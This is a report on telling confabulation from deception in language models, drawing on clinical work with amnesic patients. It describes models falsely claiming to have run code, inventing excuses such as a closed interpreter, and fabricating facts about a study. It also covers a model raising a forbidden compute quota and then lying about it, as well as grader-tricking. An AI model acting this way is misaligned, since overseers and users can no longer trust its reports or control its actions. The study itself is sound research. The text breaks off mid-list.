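# Telling confabulation from deception in language models: tests drawn from clinical neuropsychology

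## The case, the two explanations and the terms

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. They sometimes make things up, and some keep defending the invention after a user objects. At least two processes could produce this behavior. The model may be filling a gap in its knowledge while nothing inside it marks the invented content as false, which resembles what neurologists call confabulation in patients with certain kinds of memory loss. Or it may be asserting something it has registered as false, which is closer to lying. Anyone trying to fix the model needs to know which process is responsible, because teaching a model where its knowledge ends should help with gap-filling but may do nothing for lying.

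### What o3 did

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of a model OpenAI was about to release. The version Transluce tested had no code tool, so it could write programs but not run them. It still repeatedly told users that it had run code, and in 71 transcripts it said it had done so on an external laptop.

One exchange began with a user asking for a prime number. The model supplied one and stated that it had tested the number in code. The user then pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, as the sum of its digits shows, and therefore not prime. The model had never run a test, but it wrote that it had made an error copying the number from the program to the chat. This implied that the program had found a different number that was prime, so the user asked for it. The model replied that the number was lost because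 it had closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

In each reply the model defends the previous one, but none of the replies can be true. The model had no interpreter, so it could not have run a test, mistyped the output or closed a session. In another transcript, about a modular power (the remainder after dividing a large power by some number), the model was challenged and wrote that it had "re-verified" the result three ways.

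The case is useful because the claim was clearly false. When a model gets a historical date wrong, the error may come from a bad source in its training text, but no such source could explain o3's claim that it had just run a program on a laptop. In its *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025 (a system card is the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks), OpenAI conceded that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it had not finished, and invented prior experiences.

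### How comparable behaviour stands in 2026

o3 is an old model, and OpenAI now heads its system card with a notice that the system is no longer in production. Its successor did better. For GPT-5, OpenAI set up tasks that the model could not complete and counted the responses that misrepresented what had happened. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, the rate fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. With broken browsing tools it fell from 61% to 11%, and on questions about an image that the testers had taken out, from 87% to 9%.

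Those tests closely resemble GPT-5's training, though, in which OpenAI gave it impossible tasks, disabled tools and requests with missing content, and rewarded it for admitting failure. The drop was smaller in ordinary traffic, where a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of what the monitor flagged was deceptive by OpenAI's standard, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. In March 2026 OpenAI was still running these evaluations for GPT-5.4 Thinking and had added two more behaviours, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

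Other developers' models do similar things. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models, working as agents, that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained "factual errors, hallucinations, or possibly lies". The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived. In a comment on a 2026 post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader who had seen similar trouble with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately.

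The best-documented recent case comes from September 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes its own preparation with the help of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship model. In one session the model produced accurate tables from the result files, but falsely stated that a certain script generated the study's hardest questions and that the study had no way of testing questions that need many linked look-ups. It also built a ranked list of attacks a hostile reviewer might make on the study design, which it had never checked. Sánchez could find no difference in tone between the tables and the inventions. The model wrote "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine" only after he had noticed inconsistencies, distrusted its assurances and gone to the source documents.

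This is a single observation, and Sánchez does not estimate a rate from it. It differs from the o3 case in two ways. Fable 5 was working among the files it misdescribed and could have opened the script, whereas o3 had nothing to open. Fable 5 also backed down when challenged, and said it had invented the statements "to sound complete". That admission does not settle the case, because the model wrote it after its user had established the facts, and a model can make up a plausible motive.

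### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it at that moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the output of any tools. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

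The model's own earlier statements are therefore part of the context. Once a transcript contains the claim that a test was run, the most likely continuations are consistent with that claim, and a story about a closed interpreter fits it well. To use a tool, the model writes a request, outside software carries it out, and the result goes into the context as text. An investigator with the full log can therefore see whether any result arrived.

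Reasoning models such as o3 first produce what OpenAI describes as "a long internal chain of thought" and then respond. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens. Users may see none of it, or only a summary. The software may also remove it before the next turn, so the model can end up explaining an answer without access to the reasoning that produced it.

To get from the context to the probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and these numbers are called activations. A model's activations can contain the right answer even when it writes a wrong one, so its text alone may not show what information it had.

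### Lying or improvising

After o3's release, users saw the same behavior and argued about what to call it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reports in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. o3 told one user looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal that it had made several phone calls, within eight seconds, to confirm details about a café. Another user asked how often alternate candidates for a Fulbright grant receive one, and o3 gave a figure of about a third, listing private chats and in-person conversations among its sources.

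The best evidence for lying comes from the models' visible reasoning. One user in Mowshowitz's collection gave o3 a hard puzzle and found a line in its reasoning about fabricating an answer to satisfy the user, which it then did. Halstead and Westover report the same pattern in o3-mini, a smaller related model, when they asked it to carry out a piece of code exactly as written, with no shortcuts. They note that hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user and deliberate deception are hard to tell apart in a model without visible reasoning, but o3-mini's chain of thought frequently showed an intent to deceive.

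The way developers train reasoning models also gives a reason to expect such behaviour. They use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader cannot check whether the model really ran a test, an answer that mentions a test may score higher than one presented as a guess. OpenAI writes that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders even where their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty. People who favour this reading find it odd that others still look for an innocent explanation when the plan is explicit in the model's reasoning.

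The case for improvising starts from claims that would make no sense as lies. o3 sometimes told users that it had spent a weekend reading documents it had processed in under a minute. Nobody would believe this, and a model as capable as o3 could presumably work that out. The model would also gain nothing from being believed, since a user would rather wait 36 seconds than a weekend. A person given the same task might say the same thing in good faith. On this reading, the model is playing the part of a helpful assistant, and because most of its training text comes from people, it fills in the part with things people do, such as reading over a weekend, owning a laptop, mistyping a number or closing an interpreter.

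A model can contain knowledge that plays no part in what it writes. For example, a model asked to write a small child's thoughts may make them too sophisticated and then, when asked, correctly explain that no child of that age thinks that way. The same could be true of o3. If it correctly answers in a fresh conversation that it has no laptop, that does not establish that anything in it was tracking that fact while it wrote about one.

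Neither argument applies cleanly to the prime number. The line about fabricating an answer comes from a puzzle, so it is evidence about the puzzle and not about the prime. The weekend argument is also weaker here, because a user who believed that o3 had run the primality test would be more satisfied with the number, and could easily believe it. The version of o3 that OpenAI released could run Python. This makes the claim a more useful lie, but also a more natural mistake, since a model built to work with Python may well go on writing as if it had Python when it doesn't. The laptop is harder to explain as this kind of mistake, because OpenAI did not give o3 one.

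### Four terms

"Lying" and "improvising" are too vague to test, partly because "improvising" covers two different states. An actor who says he was born in Verona knows that he was not, while a person with a damaged memory who says the same may not know that it is false. Four narrower terms separate these possibilities. They all apply to a fabricated claim, which is a false statement that the model produced, for whatever reason, without support in its input, tools or training.

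A confabulation is a fabricated claim that the model produces without intending to mislead and without representing it as false. Here, a model represents a claim as false if something in its hidden reasoning or activations marks the claim as false while the model is writing it. This does not require consciousness, and it is not the same as being able to give the right answer on another occasion.

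A knowing falsehood is a statement the model makes while representing it as false. It can be innocent, as when a model writes a villain's alibi on request or improvises as an actor does. Deception is a knowing falsehood made in order to create or maintain a false belief in someone.

A guess presented as fact falls between these. The model represents the claim as unlikely or unsupported, but not as false, and states it without mentioning the doubt. A strict reader could classify some such guesses as confabulation, since the model does not represent them as false. They deserve a separate name because the model had relevant information, its own doubt, and left it out. They may also be very common. Sánchez had six leading models answer questions from a folder of financial documents padded with irrelevant ones, and asked each for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers with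 a usable confidence figure, 120 had a confidence of 80 or more, though a provisional regrading reduced that share to about half. However, a stated confidence is also model output, so a high figure beside a wrong answer may mean that the model had no doubt, or that it had doubt and did not report it.

Applied to the model's line about having closed the interpreter, the terms come apart like this:

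| Term | How the model represents the claim | Purpose required | What lies behind the line about the interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Not as false | None; an intent to mislead rules it out | The model continues the story of a Python session, and nothing in it marks the session as unreal |
| Guess presented as fact | As unlikely or unsupported | None | The model registers that nothing supports the story and leaves that out |
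| Knowing falsehood | As false | None | The model registers that there was no session and writes the line anyway, perhaps as part of a role |
| Deception | As false | To create or keep up a false belief | The model registers that there was no session and writes the line so that the user goes on trusting the number |

### Why "hallucination" does not settle it

A model's invented statements are usually called "hallucinations", a word that describes only the output. OpenAI tested o3 on factual questions about people and reported a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the earlier model o1. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right as well as more wrong. The hallucination rate would be the same whether a model's wrong answers were lies or honest mistakes.

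In practice, "hallucination" also overlaps with deception, its supposed opposite. In the deception chapter of the GPT-5 card, OpenAI writes that earlier models "would hallucinate information" when a tool was unreliable, and it counts such responses towards a deception rate. This is consistent with its definition of deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, whether or not the model intended to mislead.

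*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice and defends it at length. Following an earlier survey by Park and colleagues, it defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them. On this definition, o3's claims about running code are deception once someone shows that they recur and mislead, which doesn't require looking inside the model. One argument for the definition is that users suffer the same harm whether or not the model intended to deceive them. Another is that researchers can count cases without first settling whether a machine has beliefs or intentions. The paper also defines confabulation as plausible but false content generated without intent to deceive, so the same output can be a hallucination, a confabulation and a deception at once.

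Shi and colleagues then reintroduce process as a scale. It runs from "behavioral", where misleading outputs are side effects of training, to "strategic", where the model selects them because they serve an objective. To place a case at the strategic end, they ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as advancing it, and selects the output on that basis. The output alone does not determine where a case falls on the scale, so they place it according to the best-supported explanation.

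Their example is a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack good information and complete the sentence from patterns in its training text. It may have mixed or negative evidence available but agree with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be trying to keep the user engaged, which is easier when the user is hopeful.

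The scale does not match the four terms exactly. The first version of the supplement claim is a confabulation, and the third is deception if the model registers the claim as false. But the second, which Shi and colleagues place at the behavioral end, could be a knowing falsehood, because the contrary evidence may well be active in the model while it agrees. They say that behaviorally deceptive models may encode the correct answer internally. An investigator could therefore show that o3 was pursuing no objective without showing that it was confabulating.

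Defining deception by its effect is sensible for measuring how often models mislead people, but it is too broad for repairing a model because it groups together problems that seem to need different remedies. Shi and colleagues argue that behavioral deception responds to better training signals and better calibration, meaning a closer match between stated confidence and accuracy, whereas strategic deception calls for constraining the model's objectives and limiting its awareness of its situation. This report therefore uses a narrower definition of deception that requires intent. Applying the term then requires evidence of intent, which is hard to get.

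An episode from o3's own testing shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave the model a goal, told it to work within 100 compute credits and forbade it to change the quota. According to OpenAI's summary, the model raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual allocation, it reported that it had stayed within the limit and gave a false explanation for its success. This looks much more like deception than the prime number case does, because Apollo had given the model an objective, the model had changed the quota itself, and the false report concealed the change. But that evidence comes from the set-up, and the false report on its own reads like an excuse from a model that has lost track of what it did.

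These processes are hard to tell apart mainly because they can all produce the same apology and the same excuses about a mistyped digit and a closed interpreter. A model that confabulates will defend its claim because the claim is already in the context and a defence fits it. A model that deceives will defend the claim to keep the user believing it, and a model that guessed may defend it because it again leaves out its doubt. If each process would produce a given reply about equally often, the reply gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

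## How clinicians recognise confabulation

Neurologists meet a similar problem in people with brain damage. A patient gives a detailed but false account of yesterday, and the doctor has to work out whether the patient believes it. Clinicians have studied such patients since the nineteenth century. They have sorted confabulations into types, designed tests that elicit them, and described signs that are supposed to distinguish them from lies. An investigator could look for most of these signs in a language model, but several are weak evidence even in patients.

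### What patients say

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man. A neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement, and he admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. C had Korsakoff's syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually in heavy drinkers, damages memory far more than any other ability. His IQ was 90, about ten points below its estimated level before the illness.

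After roughly ten weeks in a London hospital, C said that he had been there for two days and that he was on the coast of Essex. He gave the year as 1976, when it was the early 2000s, and his age as 42. He talked about a job sorting and weighing chickens, "a sort of quality control of the beasts". Much of what he said had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held some 30 years earlier. He also said that his brother had moved abroad and that they had not met in ages, although his brother was visiting him every week.

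Korsakoff's syndrome is the classic cause of confabulation. Doctors now see confabulation most often after a head injury, encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), or the rupture of an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) on the anterior communicating artery, a tiny vessel at the front of the brain. People with Alzheimer's disease often confabulate too.

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman, Patient 1, with a ruptured aneurysm of this kind. She did not think she was in a hospital. She walked into another patient's room and called it her living room, and she left a test session because she thought she had to watch her children, who were playing on the terrace. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that nobody had fed her little boy yet. She regularly became upset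 when the staff reminded her that all her children were adults, but the reminders made no lasting difference. After four months without improvement, the clinic moved her to a closed unit.

Other patients explain contradictions away. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* reports on A.R., a 77-year-old woman. When she saw pictures of foreign cities, she would describe journeys there that she had never made. When her doctors asked about them, she gave plausible reasons for the discrepancies, including why she had no photographs.

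Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with damage to the front of his brain. Henry correctly said that he was married and had four children, but he thought he had been married for four months instead of 30 years. When someone asked how he could have four children after four months, he said that they were adopted, which was false. Clinicians call the wrong answer about the marriage a primary confabulation, and the story that defends it a secondary confabulation.

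o3's story about the closed interpreter has the same form as Henry's story about the adoption. StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, warns that contradicting patients may prolong their confabulation as they try to explain their accounts, so a model that invents more after each challenge is behaving as such a patient might. But a liar faced with the same questions would also need new stories.

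### From Bonhoeffer's types to Schnider's criterion

In 1901 the German neurologist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished two types of confabulation, according to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation: Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*. Momentary confabulations seemed to cover a memory gap that a question had exposed, and he also attributed them to embarrassment. Fantastic confabulations went well beyond what was needed for that and were often grossly implausible.

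Bonhoeffer's types depend on guessing why the patient is speaking. In 1987 Kopelman instead distinguished provoked confabulations, which come in response to questions that probe memory, from spontaneous ones, which come without such a prompt. This is still the most familiar classification, but it is hard to apply. Schnider and colleagues point out that an examiner can never be sure of not having provoked a confabulation, since merely watching a patient might be enough. Other researchers had also come to use "spontaneous" to mean elaborate or severe, which the distinction does not imply.

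Schnider and colleagues therefore adopted a stricter criterion, which an earlier researcher had suggested in 1972. They counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had acted on a confabulation at least once. For example, a man who says he is going to address parliament qualifies only if he also acts on that belief, such as by packing his suitcase for the trip.

They used this criterion to test whether spontaneous confabulation is simply the severe form of provoked confabulation. They tested 16 patients with severe amnesia, all of whom could recall at most four words of a list after a delay. Six met the criterion. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, which are words that a patient "recalls" although they were never on the list.

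The six did not produce more intrusions than the other ten, though they should have if there were only one disorder. Patient 1, the woman with the suitcase, produced none, and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list. A 42-year-old woman with a head injury produced 37, yet she knew where she was, never confabulated in conversation and never acted on a false belief. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which each problem can occur without the other, a double dissociation. It suggests that the two problems have different causes.

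The study also tested the common idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps. The researchers asked 30 questions, 15 of them about people, places and words that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" There is nothing to remember about these, so any answer fills a gap. On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15, the spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, and most of the patients answered none. However, only five spontaneous confabulators took this test, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

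A picture test gave a much clearer result. Participants watched a long series of pictures and indicated which ones had come up before. An hour later they did a second run with the same kind of series, but different pictures recurred. The researchers told them to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the second. Every spontaneous confabulator who took the test showed a larger rise in false alarms from the first run to the second than any other participant. They had evidently stored the pictures but mistook ones from an hour earlier for ones they had just seen. Some theories of the disorder treat this mistake as its cause.

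Provoked confabulation was unrelated to this mistake but was associated with better memory. Patients who recalled more of the real words also tended to produce more false ones. Schnider and colleagues suggest that searching a damaged memory more widely brings up more of both. OpenAI explained o3's high hallucination rate in a similar way.

### Four forms in 29 patients

*Forms of confabulation* (2012) compared four forms in 29 amnesic patients. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues treated intrusions as a separate form. They used Bonhoeffer's term "momentary" for false statements made in conversation or in answer to questions, which Kopelman had called provoked. Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, their name for Schnider's type, required the patient both to act on the false belief and to be disoriented. The fourth form was fantastic confabulation.

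Ten patients were behaviourally spontaneous confabulators. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, and one kept preparing for dinner guests. Only one patient, a 34-year-old man, was a fantastic confabulator. He said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy. He gave more false answers to a standard questionnaire than anyone else, but produced only one intrusion and mostly stayed in his room.

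Intrusions were again unrelated to the other forms. Momentary confabulation overlapped with the behaviourally spontaneous form, since patients who acted on their false beliefs gave about twice as many false answers to the questionnaire as the others. But the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the questions about time and place, and one patient who acted on false beliefs gave only one false answer.

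The ten patients averaged 9.3 out of 20 on a test of orientation, compared with 16.6 for the others. The test asks for such things as the date and the name of the hospital. This score alone classified 93% of the patients correctly, but disorientation was one of the criteria for the group, which makes the result less impressive.

A learning task avoids this circularity. Patients had to predict which of two faces would have a black disc on its nose. The disc usually stayed with the same face but occasionally moved. When the disc did not appear, a patient should have switched to the other face on the next trial. Patients who acted on their confabulations stayed with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients. This fits their behaviour on the ward, where the patient who leaves for work sets off again despite never having arrived.

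These dissociations matter for testing models. The number of false words a patient recalls from a list does not predict whether the same patient will act on a false belief, such as by leaving to feed a child who has long since grown up. A model's error rate on trivia may likewise be a poor guide to whether it misreports its own actions. Tests meant to settle a dispute over a model's claim to have run code should therefore use claims about running code.

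### Drawing confabulation out and scoring it

Nahum and colleagues used the Confabulation Battery, a questionnaire developed by the neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba. It asks about facts of the patient's own life, particular events, general knowledge, and the present time and place. It also includes questions about events and facts to which the right answer is "I don't know". The examiner counts the false answers in each category. Healthy people normally give none that count as confabulations, while all 19 patients who took the battery in the 2012 study gave at least one.

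Kopelman gave the battery to C and compared his answers with those of an earlier confabulating patient, two people with brain damage who did not confabulate, and two controls of similar age. C confabulated most about events, but also about his own life and whereabouts. He had a raised score on the "I don't know" questions about events. He answered one of the unanswerable questions about facts by saying that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. He also believed that Monroe had been assassinated, which Kopelman considers an understandable error. The examiner therefore has to judge which wrong answers are mere mistakes, and needs someone who knows the facts of the patient's life to check answers about it.

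Few patients give false answers to questions with no right answer, although such questions seem well suited to detecting people who fill gaps. In the 2012 study, false answers to the battery's "I don't know" questions were so rare that the researchers did not analyse them separately. Nahum and colleagues also reused the questions about Princess Lolita and other non-existent things. Patients who answered more of these gave more false answers on the battery, so filling gaps may explain part of momentary confabulation. However, only five of 25 patients answered any of them, so this correlation depends on very few people.

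The analogy between patients and models fails for unanswerable questions. When asked "Who is Princess Lolita?", most amnesic patients, including most of those who confabulate, admit that they have never heard of her. OpenAI's questions about an image that the testers had removed are a close equivalent, and o3 gave misleading answers to the great majority of them. A model that answers every unanswerable question fills gaps far more readily than patients who confabulate.

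A questionnaire also misses what patients say and do unprompted. Carers can record this behaviour on an observation scale, the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List. *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools Used in the Assessment of Alcohol-Related Cognitive Impairment*, a review, reports that the list separated Korsakoff patients from other people with alcohol problems better than the Confabulation Battery did. But the carers knew each person's diagnosis, which may have influenced their ratings. Deciding beforehand that a model is lying could likewise influence how someone labels its transcripts.

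### Lying, malingering and delusion

A high score on these tests shows that a patient says false things, but not whether the patient believes them. Hirstein writes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, that people who study confabulators agree that these patients are not deliberately lying. He adds that the patients usually have an obvious motive to lie, which is to appear normal and healthy.

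The best support for this consensus comes from patients who act on their confabulations. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient at his clinic but was convinced that she worked there, and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her own patients. A young lawyer with encephalitis desperately searched for her files because she thought she was due in court. Someone who had invented the court date to impress the staff would have no reason to search for the files.

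Most confabulating patients do not show by their actions that they believe what they say. Patient 9 in the 1996 study was a 53-year-old woman who did not know the year and made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. Asked about her plans for the day, she invented unrealistic activities but never tried to carry them out. Schnider and colleagues write that her behaviour never showed whether she believed what she said. With a patient like her, doctors have to rely largely on the medical history. They know that she had a stroke after an aneurysm burst and that such damage can make people confabulate.

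This seriously limits the analogy, because a chatbot answering questions is much more like Patient 9 than like the lawyer. Its false statements are replies to questions, and it often has no chance to act on them. It also has no medical history to make one explanation more likely from the start.

How a statement sounds does not help much either. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reports that bizarre or fantastic confabulations made up less than 5% of the total in studies that counted them. The rest were plausible, and nobody could have recognised them without knowing the patient's life. For example, a patient called MG, while waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend. The radiologist suspected nothing, although there was no friend.

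Malingering, which means faking or exaggerating an illness for some advantage, is in principle easier to tell apart from confabulation, because malingerers claim a memory problem while confabulating patients typically deny theirs or play it down. Clinicians also have forced-choice tests for feigned memory loss.

Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. The usual rule is that confabulations are false memories, associated with Korsakoff's syndrome, and delusions are false beliefs, associated with schizophrenia. StatPearls calls the research on this distinction inconclusive and says the two may lie on one spectrum. The distinction hardly matters for deciding whether someone is lying, since a deluded person is also sincere.

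These difficulties help explain why the field still has no agreed diagnostic criteria for confabulation, as Brooks (2022) notes in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*.

### Hirstein's definition

Each part of the older definition of confabulation, a false report about a memory, is open to objection. Hirstein gives the example of a Korsakoff patient who gets the day of the week wrong four times and then happens to say correctly that it is Tuesday. The correct answer seems to come from the same process as the false ones. Some researchers also count drawings and pointing, which are not reports, as confabulation. Some patients confabulate about things other than memories. People who deny that they are paralysed may say that arthritis keeps them from moving an arm, and split-brain patients invent reasons for their own actions.

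Hirstein therefore defines confabulation by how a claim stands to the evidence and to the person's knowledge of that evidence. On this view, a person confabulates a claim if and only if all of the following hold:

1. The person makes the claim.
2. The person believes it.
3. The thought behind it is ill-grounded.
4. The person does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. The person should know this.
6. The person is confident of the claim.

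The fifth condition means that a properly working brain would have rejected the claim. In Hirstein's account, one system produces a bad memory or perception, and a second system, which should check it, lets it through. This explains why many patients with damaged memory never confabulate. Their checking still works, so they say they cannot remember.

For o3's claim to have tested a number in code, an investigator can establish from a log whether the model made the claim and whether it had grounds for it. The model's confidence is at least partly visible in its wording. The dispute is about whether the model believed the claim and whether it registered that it had no grounds. The definition identifies these questions but gives no method for answering them.

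Hirstein's fourth condition also applies to guesses presented as fact. A model that registers that nothing supports its story fails this condition, so it is not confabulating in his sense. Bortolotti is stricter, and counts people who report something they know to be ill-grounded as lying or deceiving in some form. That seems too harsh for a model that is somewhat uncertain and doesn't say so, but it is a reason not to treat such guesses as innocent gap-filling.

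*'Faultless' ignorance* (2009) objects that definitions of this type do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation. Someone who confidently repeats a baseless rumour could meet all six conditions without having anything like C's disorder. The same is true of a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text. The definition of a fabricated claim used for models excludes this case because the myth has some support, however poor, in the training text.

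### Confabulations that flatter the patient

Patient 1, who could not remember what had happened that morning, wrongly thought she was a young mother with a house of her own. If patients' errors often make their situation seem better than it is, their wishes may be shaping what they say.

In the thesis *Confabulation: Constructing motivated memories*, Fotopoulou (2005) studied 13 people with severe confabulation and found that spontaneous confabulations had a positive emotional bias in patients with damage on both sides of the brain. In *Is the content of confabulation positive?*, Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues (2008) elicited false memories from ten confabulating patients, four amnesic patients who did not confabulate and ten healthy people. Nahum and colleagues cite this work as evidence that confabulations are often pleasant.

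The groups are small, and there are many exceptions. One patient in the 2012 study believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. A patient in the 1996 study went to a physician because he was deeply worried that he would not get leave from military service the next day. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* found that pleasant emotion did not affect the process that Schnider's group holds responsible for acting on false beliefs. These findings suggest that wishes can influence the content of some confabulations without causing patients to confabulate.

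Even on this modest version, patients who are not trying to deceive anyone can produce stories that favour them, so a claim that benefits its speaker is not necessarily a lie. This applies to o3's claim to have tested its number, which people would tend to treat as a lie because it made the answer look better. Training that rewards mentioning a test could affect a model in a similar way to a wish, even if nothing in the model represents that a particular test did not happen.

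Whether a claim benefits the speaker still helps to distinguish lying from confabulation. Lies usually benefit the speaker, while confabulations do so only some of the time, so a claim with no conceivable benefit is stronger evidence of confabulation than a beneficial claim is of lying. o3's claim that it spent a weekend reading documents is an example of a claim with no conceivable benefit.

### Kopelman's types applied to a model

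*The Character of Confabulation*, a study presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turned Kopelman's types into measurements. It takes spontaneous confabulation to be confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked confabulation to be a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. Three numbers stand in for the clinical features:

- Confidence of delivery is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when one continuation is much more likely than the rest.
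- Narrative detail is an elaboration ratio.
- Failure of self-monitoring is the gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence.

The study applied these measurements to 200 answers to general-knowledge questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). With reasoning off, it refused to answer 69% of the time. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without, so here too more correct answers came with more confabulated ones.

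The study checked its categories against 50 answers labelled by hand. Agreement was 0.71 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic measurements therefore sorted the answers much as people did, which is useful for comparing models that have equal accuracy but fail differently.

The study has no test for deception, so it cannot show that any of these answers was a confabulation rather than a lie. A model could also give a long, fluent answer that it internally represented as false. The self-monitoring measure is particularly ambiguous, because a model that reports high confidence when its actual confidence is low may be failing to monitor itself or may be presenting a guess as fact. Agreement with hand labels does not rule out deception, since the labellers saw the same outputs and could not see what the model represented as false.

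The word "spontaneous" has also changed meaning. Every answer in the study responded to a question, so all the inventions were provoked by Kopelman's original distinction. None would meet Schnider's criterion either, because a model answering trivia has nothing to act on.

Models that work as agents can act on what they make up. In the closest published parallel to packing a suitcase for parliament, the Claude agents that AI Digest followed invented email addresses for charities and journalists, then sent messages to them. Sending the messages would have been pointless if the agents had recognised the addresses as fake, unless the aim was to look busy.

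An agent's action is weaker evidence of false belief than the suitcase, however. A patient who leaves the ward puts time and effort into acting on the false belief. An agent's action is a few more tokens of text, which the model produces in the same way as the claim. Once an invented address is in the context, a message to that address is a likely continuation, and this could be true even if something in the model marks the address as invented. An action is most informative when it hinders the agent's progress on its task and is unlikely to be seen.

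| Clinical sign | Counterpart in a model | Does it separate confabulation from deception? | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, detailed, plausible account | Low entropy and an elaborate answer | No, fits both | Already run on models (*The Character of Confabulation*) |
| Answers a question whose right answer is "I don't know" | Describes an image that is not there | No, fits both; shows only that the model fabricates | Already run on models (OpenAI) |
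| Invents a new story when contradicted | Explains a missing test by a closed interpreter | No, fits both | Already run on models, as informal challenges to o3 |
| The account flatters the speaker | The claim makes the model's work look better | No, fits both; a claim with no use points towards confabulation | Run only on people |
| Wrong about the date, the place and the situation | Wrong about its tools or its task when asked neutrally | Weakly; a model keeping up a lie could give the same answers | Run only on people; version for models proposed here |
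| Takes a picture from an earlier run for a current one | Attributes material from one document or session to another | Partly; such errors point towards confabulation when they serve no purpose | Run only on people; version for models proposed here |
| Acts on the false belief | Relies on the claim in later steps, at a cost to its task and with nobody watching | Yes, better than the other signs, though less well than in patients | Run only on people; version for models proposed here |
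| Brain damage known to cause confabulation | None in an ordinary model | Supports confabulation in patients; unavailable for models | Run only on people |

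## Step one: find out whether the model held the truth

A model cannot knowingly state a falsehood unless something in it marks the claim as false, so the first step is to check what information the model had. If it had no access to the truth, it was very unlikely to be lying, which leaves confabulation or a guess presented as fact. If it did have access, it may have been lying, but it may also have failed to use the information.

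### List what the model could read

The investigator first reconstructs the context as it stood when the model wrote the claim. This includes the conversation, the list of tools, every tool result and every file the model had opened. It includes hidden reasoning only if the software had not yet removed it. The investigator then marks whether each item supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.

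This list could largely settle whether Fable 5 held the truth when it wrongly stated that a certain script had generated the study's hardest questions. If Fable 5 had opened the script earlier in the session, its context contained text that contradicted the claim. If the script was only on the disk, the model knew no more about it than a person who has never opened the file.

The prime number case is harder to judge because no line in the conversation stated that no code had run. When o3 first claimed to have tested the number, its context contained no result from any program, but a missing result is evidence only to a reader who knows that a real test would have left one. By the time o3 blamed a copying error, the context also contained the user's point that the number was divisible by 3. The compute credits case is clearer because o3 had raised the quota to 500 itself. Unless the software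 had trimmed the transcript, its command was still in the context when it reported staying within the limit.

### Three grounds for ascribing a belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give rules for moving from such a list to a belief. They wanted to detect knowing falsehoods and deliberately left intent aside. On their definition, a model believes a statement in a given context if at least one of these holds:

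1. **Contextual evidence.** The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
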